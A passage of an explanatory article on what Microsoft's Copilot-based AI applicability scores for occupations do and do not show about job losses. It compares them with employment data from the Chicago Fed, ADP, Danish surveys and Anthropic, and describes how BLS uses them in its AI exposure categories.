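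Some reporters were suspicious of these assurances. Gizmodo said that Microsoft, which sells Copilot, would naturally want to play down how disruptive its technology could be. Windows Central predicted that employers would use productivity gains to justify smaller teams, and noted that Microsoft had reportedly laid off more than 15,000 people that year. The authors, all Microsoft employees at the time, say in the paper that the views are theirs alone.

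Microsoft's commercial interest in AI is a good reason to doubt any promise that AI won't replace jobs, and the data can't support such a promise either. But readers don't have to trust Microsoft to see that the study doesn't show job losses, because the published formula includes no measure of what happened to workers. The researchers also included their warning in the first version, before the headlines appeared.

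### Why doing a task is different from eliminating a job

Even when AI does part of a job well, employers still have to decide what to do with the time it saves. Suppose a translation agency has ten translators, and AI raises each one's weekly output from 100 pages to 125. With that same gain, the agency needs eight translators if clients still want 1,000 pages a week, ten if lower prices raise orders to 1,250, and twelve if they raise orders to 1,500.

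Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. Employers can also give people other work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 Danish occupations and found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job.

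Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, whose jobs grew in number even though cash machines automated a core part of their work. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time building relationships with customers.

The example shows that an occupation can lose a core task and still grow, but not that this usually happens. By contrast, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% between 2025 and 2035 as companies use automated phone systems, according to the news site TechInformed.

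A job also involves more than the activities in a database. In their Microsoft clarification, the researchers note that O\*NET may list "writing reports" but doesn't capture the judgment, expertise and ethical considerations needed to write them well. The formula also adds up activities one at a time, so it can't show when a single remaining activity is enough to keep someone employed. For example, if AI writes all of a museum's notices, somebody still has to be in the gallery to help visitors.

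### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a technology does work in place of people, and augmentation means that it helps people do their own work better. Tomlinson and colleagues say it is a mistake to conclude that a high AI-action score means an occupation will be automated and lose jobs, or that a high user-goal score means augmentation will make its workers more productive and raise their wages. They argue that the effects on jobs and wages depend on business decisions that are hard to predict and on what new kinds of work appear.

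The labels also don't record whether AI took work from anyone. Suppose someone asks Copilot to edit a job application. Editing is both the user goal and the AI action, so the conversation counts toward both of an editor's scores. Without Copilot, the applicant might have paid an editor, edited the application alone or sent it unedited. AI has taken work from an editor only in the first case, but the labels are the same in all three.

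Anthropic's researchers come closer to this distinction in how they classify Claude conversations. They count a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, and as augmentation if the user works through a draft with Claude, learns something or has work checked. This shows how people divide a task with the chatbot, but not whether an employer needs fewer workers, since a technical writer who hands over all the formatting may write more instead.

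### What happened to jobs from 2019 to 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses BLS data to compare the scores with changes in employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. It covers the highest- and lowest-scoring occupations from the first version of the Microsoft study, but only those that also appeared in Frey and Osborne's 2017 forecast of automation, which left 38 from the top list and 35 from the bottom.

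| | 38 high-scoring occupations | 35 low-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 2019 | about 8.3 million | 3.97 million |
| Employment in 2024 | 8.62 million | 3.91 million |
| Change in employment | +4% | −1% |
| Average annual wage in 2024 | $77,138 | $70,363 |
| Change in average wage since 2019 | +22% | +25% |

Overall, then, the high-scoring group gained about 336,000 jobs while the low-scoring group shrank slightly. But results for individual occupations varied enormously, as these examples show:

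| Occupation | Score in first version | Change in jobs | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.49 | −9% | +14% |
| Sales representatives of services | 0.46 | +14% | +22% |
| Writers and authors | 0.45 | +4% | +16% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.44 | −7% | +22% |
| Telemarketers | 0.40 | −51% | +22% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.38 | −33% | +22% |
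| Management analysts | 0.35 | +26% | +20% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.01 | +28% | +26% |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.01 | −42% | +26% |

The high-scoring group's growth depends heavily on a few large occupations. Broady and colleagues give separate figures for 36 high-scoring occupations and 34 low-scoring ones. Employment fell in 22 of the high-scoring occupations (61%) and 18 of the low-scoring ones (53%).

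AI is also not the obvious explanation for the steepest declines. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of computerization in 2017, years before ChatGPT. Jobs for roofers' helpers fell by 42%, even though a chatbot can do almost none of their work.

Translators and writers featured prominently in the headlines. Employment fell 9% for translators and rose 4% for writers, while wages in both occupations grew more slowly than the high-scoring group's average. The weak figures for translators are consistent with AI reducing demand for them, but the pandemic could also have contributed. The data end in 2024, so they don't show how either occupation fared as AI improved in 2025 and 2026.

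The whole comparison is hard to interpret because most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reflects the pandemic and the recovery from it. The high-scoring group's employment fell by about 4% in 2020, compared with almost 10% for the low-scoring group, and it grew fastest in 2022. In the last year of the data, when chatbots were more widely available, employment slipped from 8.66 million to 8.62 million in the high-scoring group while it grew by 2.4% in the low-scoring group. One year is too short to establish a trend, but the reversal is a reason not to treat the 4% rise as evidence that AI is harmless.

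The comparison also leaves out the roughly 700 occupations between the two extremes. Broady and colleagues don't compare similar workers with and without AI, or separate AI's effects from other changes in the economy. They acknowledge that their findings don't prove that AI caused any of the changes they found.

Some of the matching is questionable too. Broady and colleagues give a score of 0.44 to machine-tool operators, who run computer-controlled machines, but the Microsoft study lists a much smaller occupation, machine-tool programmers, who write the instructions. They also replace concierges with a category that includes baggage porters and bellhops, and archivists with one that includes curators and museum workers. They count about 190,000 more workers in 38 high-scoring occupations in 2023 than the Microsoft study's employment figures show for all 40. The extra workers are about 2%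 of the group, so they probably don't change the overall result much.

Using scores from the first version makes a bigger difference, because Tomlinson and colleagues had not yet adjusted them for physical tasks. The high-scoring group therefore includes hosts and hostesses, an occupation of about 425,000 people that has since dropped out of the top 40.

Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure to AI "does not map mechanically onto job loss", and their data support this. Earlier in the paper, however, they say the Microsoft results show that writing, sales and customer service occupations are "now highly susceptible to automation", an interpretation that Tomlinson and colleagues warn against.

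### Newer evidence from other measures

Studies using other measures of exposure have also found little evidence of widespread job losses, but there are worrying signs for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed records from ADP, a large payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms in these records rose about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

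Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was also concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly used the Eloundou scores to measure exposure, but they also tried alternative measures, including the Microsoft scores, and report that the gap persists.

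The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some differences between more and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Education may also explain part of it. When the researchers accounted for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to about 9.

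*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory, used an exposure measure based partly on Claude conversations. It compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30% who had no measured exposure, and found no clear difference in how unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

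They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate, on average, since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to school.

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who actually used AI, which exposure scores don't measure. They linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024, using chatbots had hardly changed average earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%.

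Jobs for young people in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but firms that had adopted AI were not driving the decline. This weakens the case that AI caused it, at least through the firms using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that comparing adopters with other firms is difficult, because adopters may differ in other ways and the other firms may already be changing their plans in anticipation.

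The Danish comparison could also miss losses that affect a whole occupation. If customers use a chatbot instead of hiring a professional, professionals may lose work whether or not they use AI themselves. The 11 occupations include journalists and customer support specialists, but not translators.

If AI is already reducing employment, the best evidence suggests that it is doing so through fewer openings for people starting their careers. An applicability score can't show this because it is the same for everyone in an occupation, regardless of age.

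### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the scores

The Microsoft scores are now used in official statistics. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, dated August 27, 2026, sorts 831 occupations by their exposure to AI. The categories accompany the agency's employment projections for 2025 to 2035 and are meant to help people plan their careers.

BLS combined five sources. Three estimate what AI could do in theory: the Eloundou scores, a measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans based on the abilities jobs require, and one by Eisfeldt and colleagues based on a language model's ratings of tasks. The other two, Anthropic's study of Claude and Microsoft's study of Copilot, use observed conversations. BLS used a later version of Microsoft's scores that includes the adjustment for physical tasks.

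The five measures use different scales, so BLS replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower on the same measure. This suits the Microsoft scores, which are meaningful only when compared with each other. BLS estimated ranks for 75 occupations where a source lacked data.

Each occupation then received two numbers, the median of its three theoretical ranks and the median of its two observed ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.50 and 0.90 would get 0.80 and 0.70. The median of two ranks is their average, so the rank based on Microsoft's scores has half the weight in the second number.

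A clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of numbers into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. The highest contains 206 occupations, according to TechInformed, or about a quarter of the total. The categories depend on how occupations rank against each other, so they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation.

BLS says that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity. They don't estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers, or distinguish automation from augmentation. A rating of "very high" doesn't necessarily mean that employment will decline, nor does "low" mean that an occupation is safe. BLS also warns that the theoretical measures are based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

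Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" category, but BLS projects different outcomes for them. It expects employment to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, among customer service representatives by 2035 and to grow by nearly 4% among web developers, according to TechInformed.
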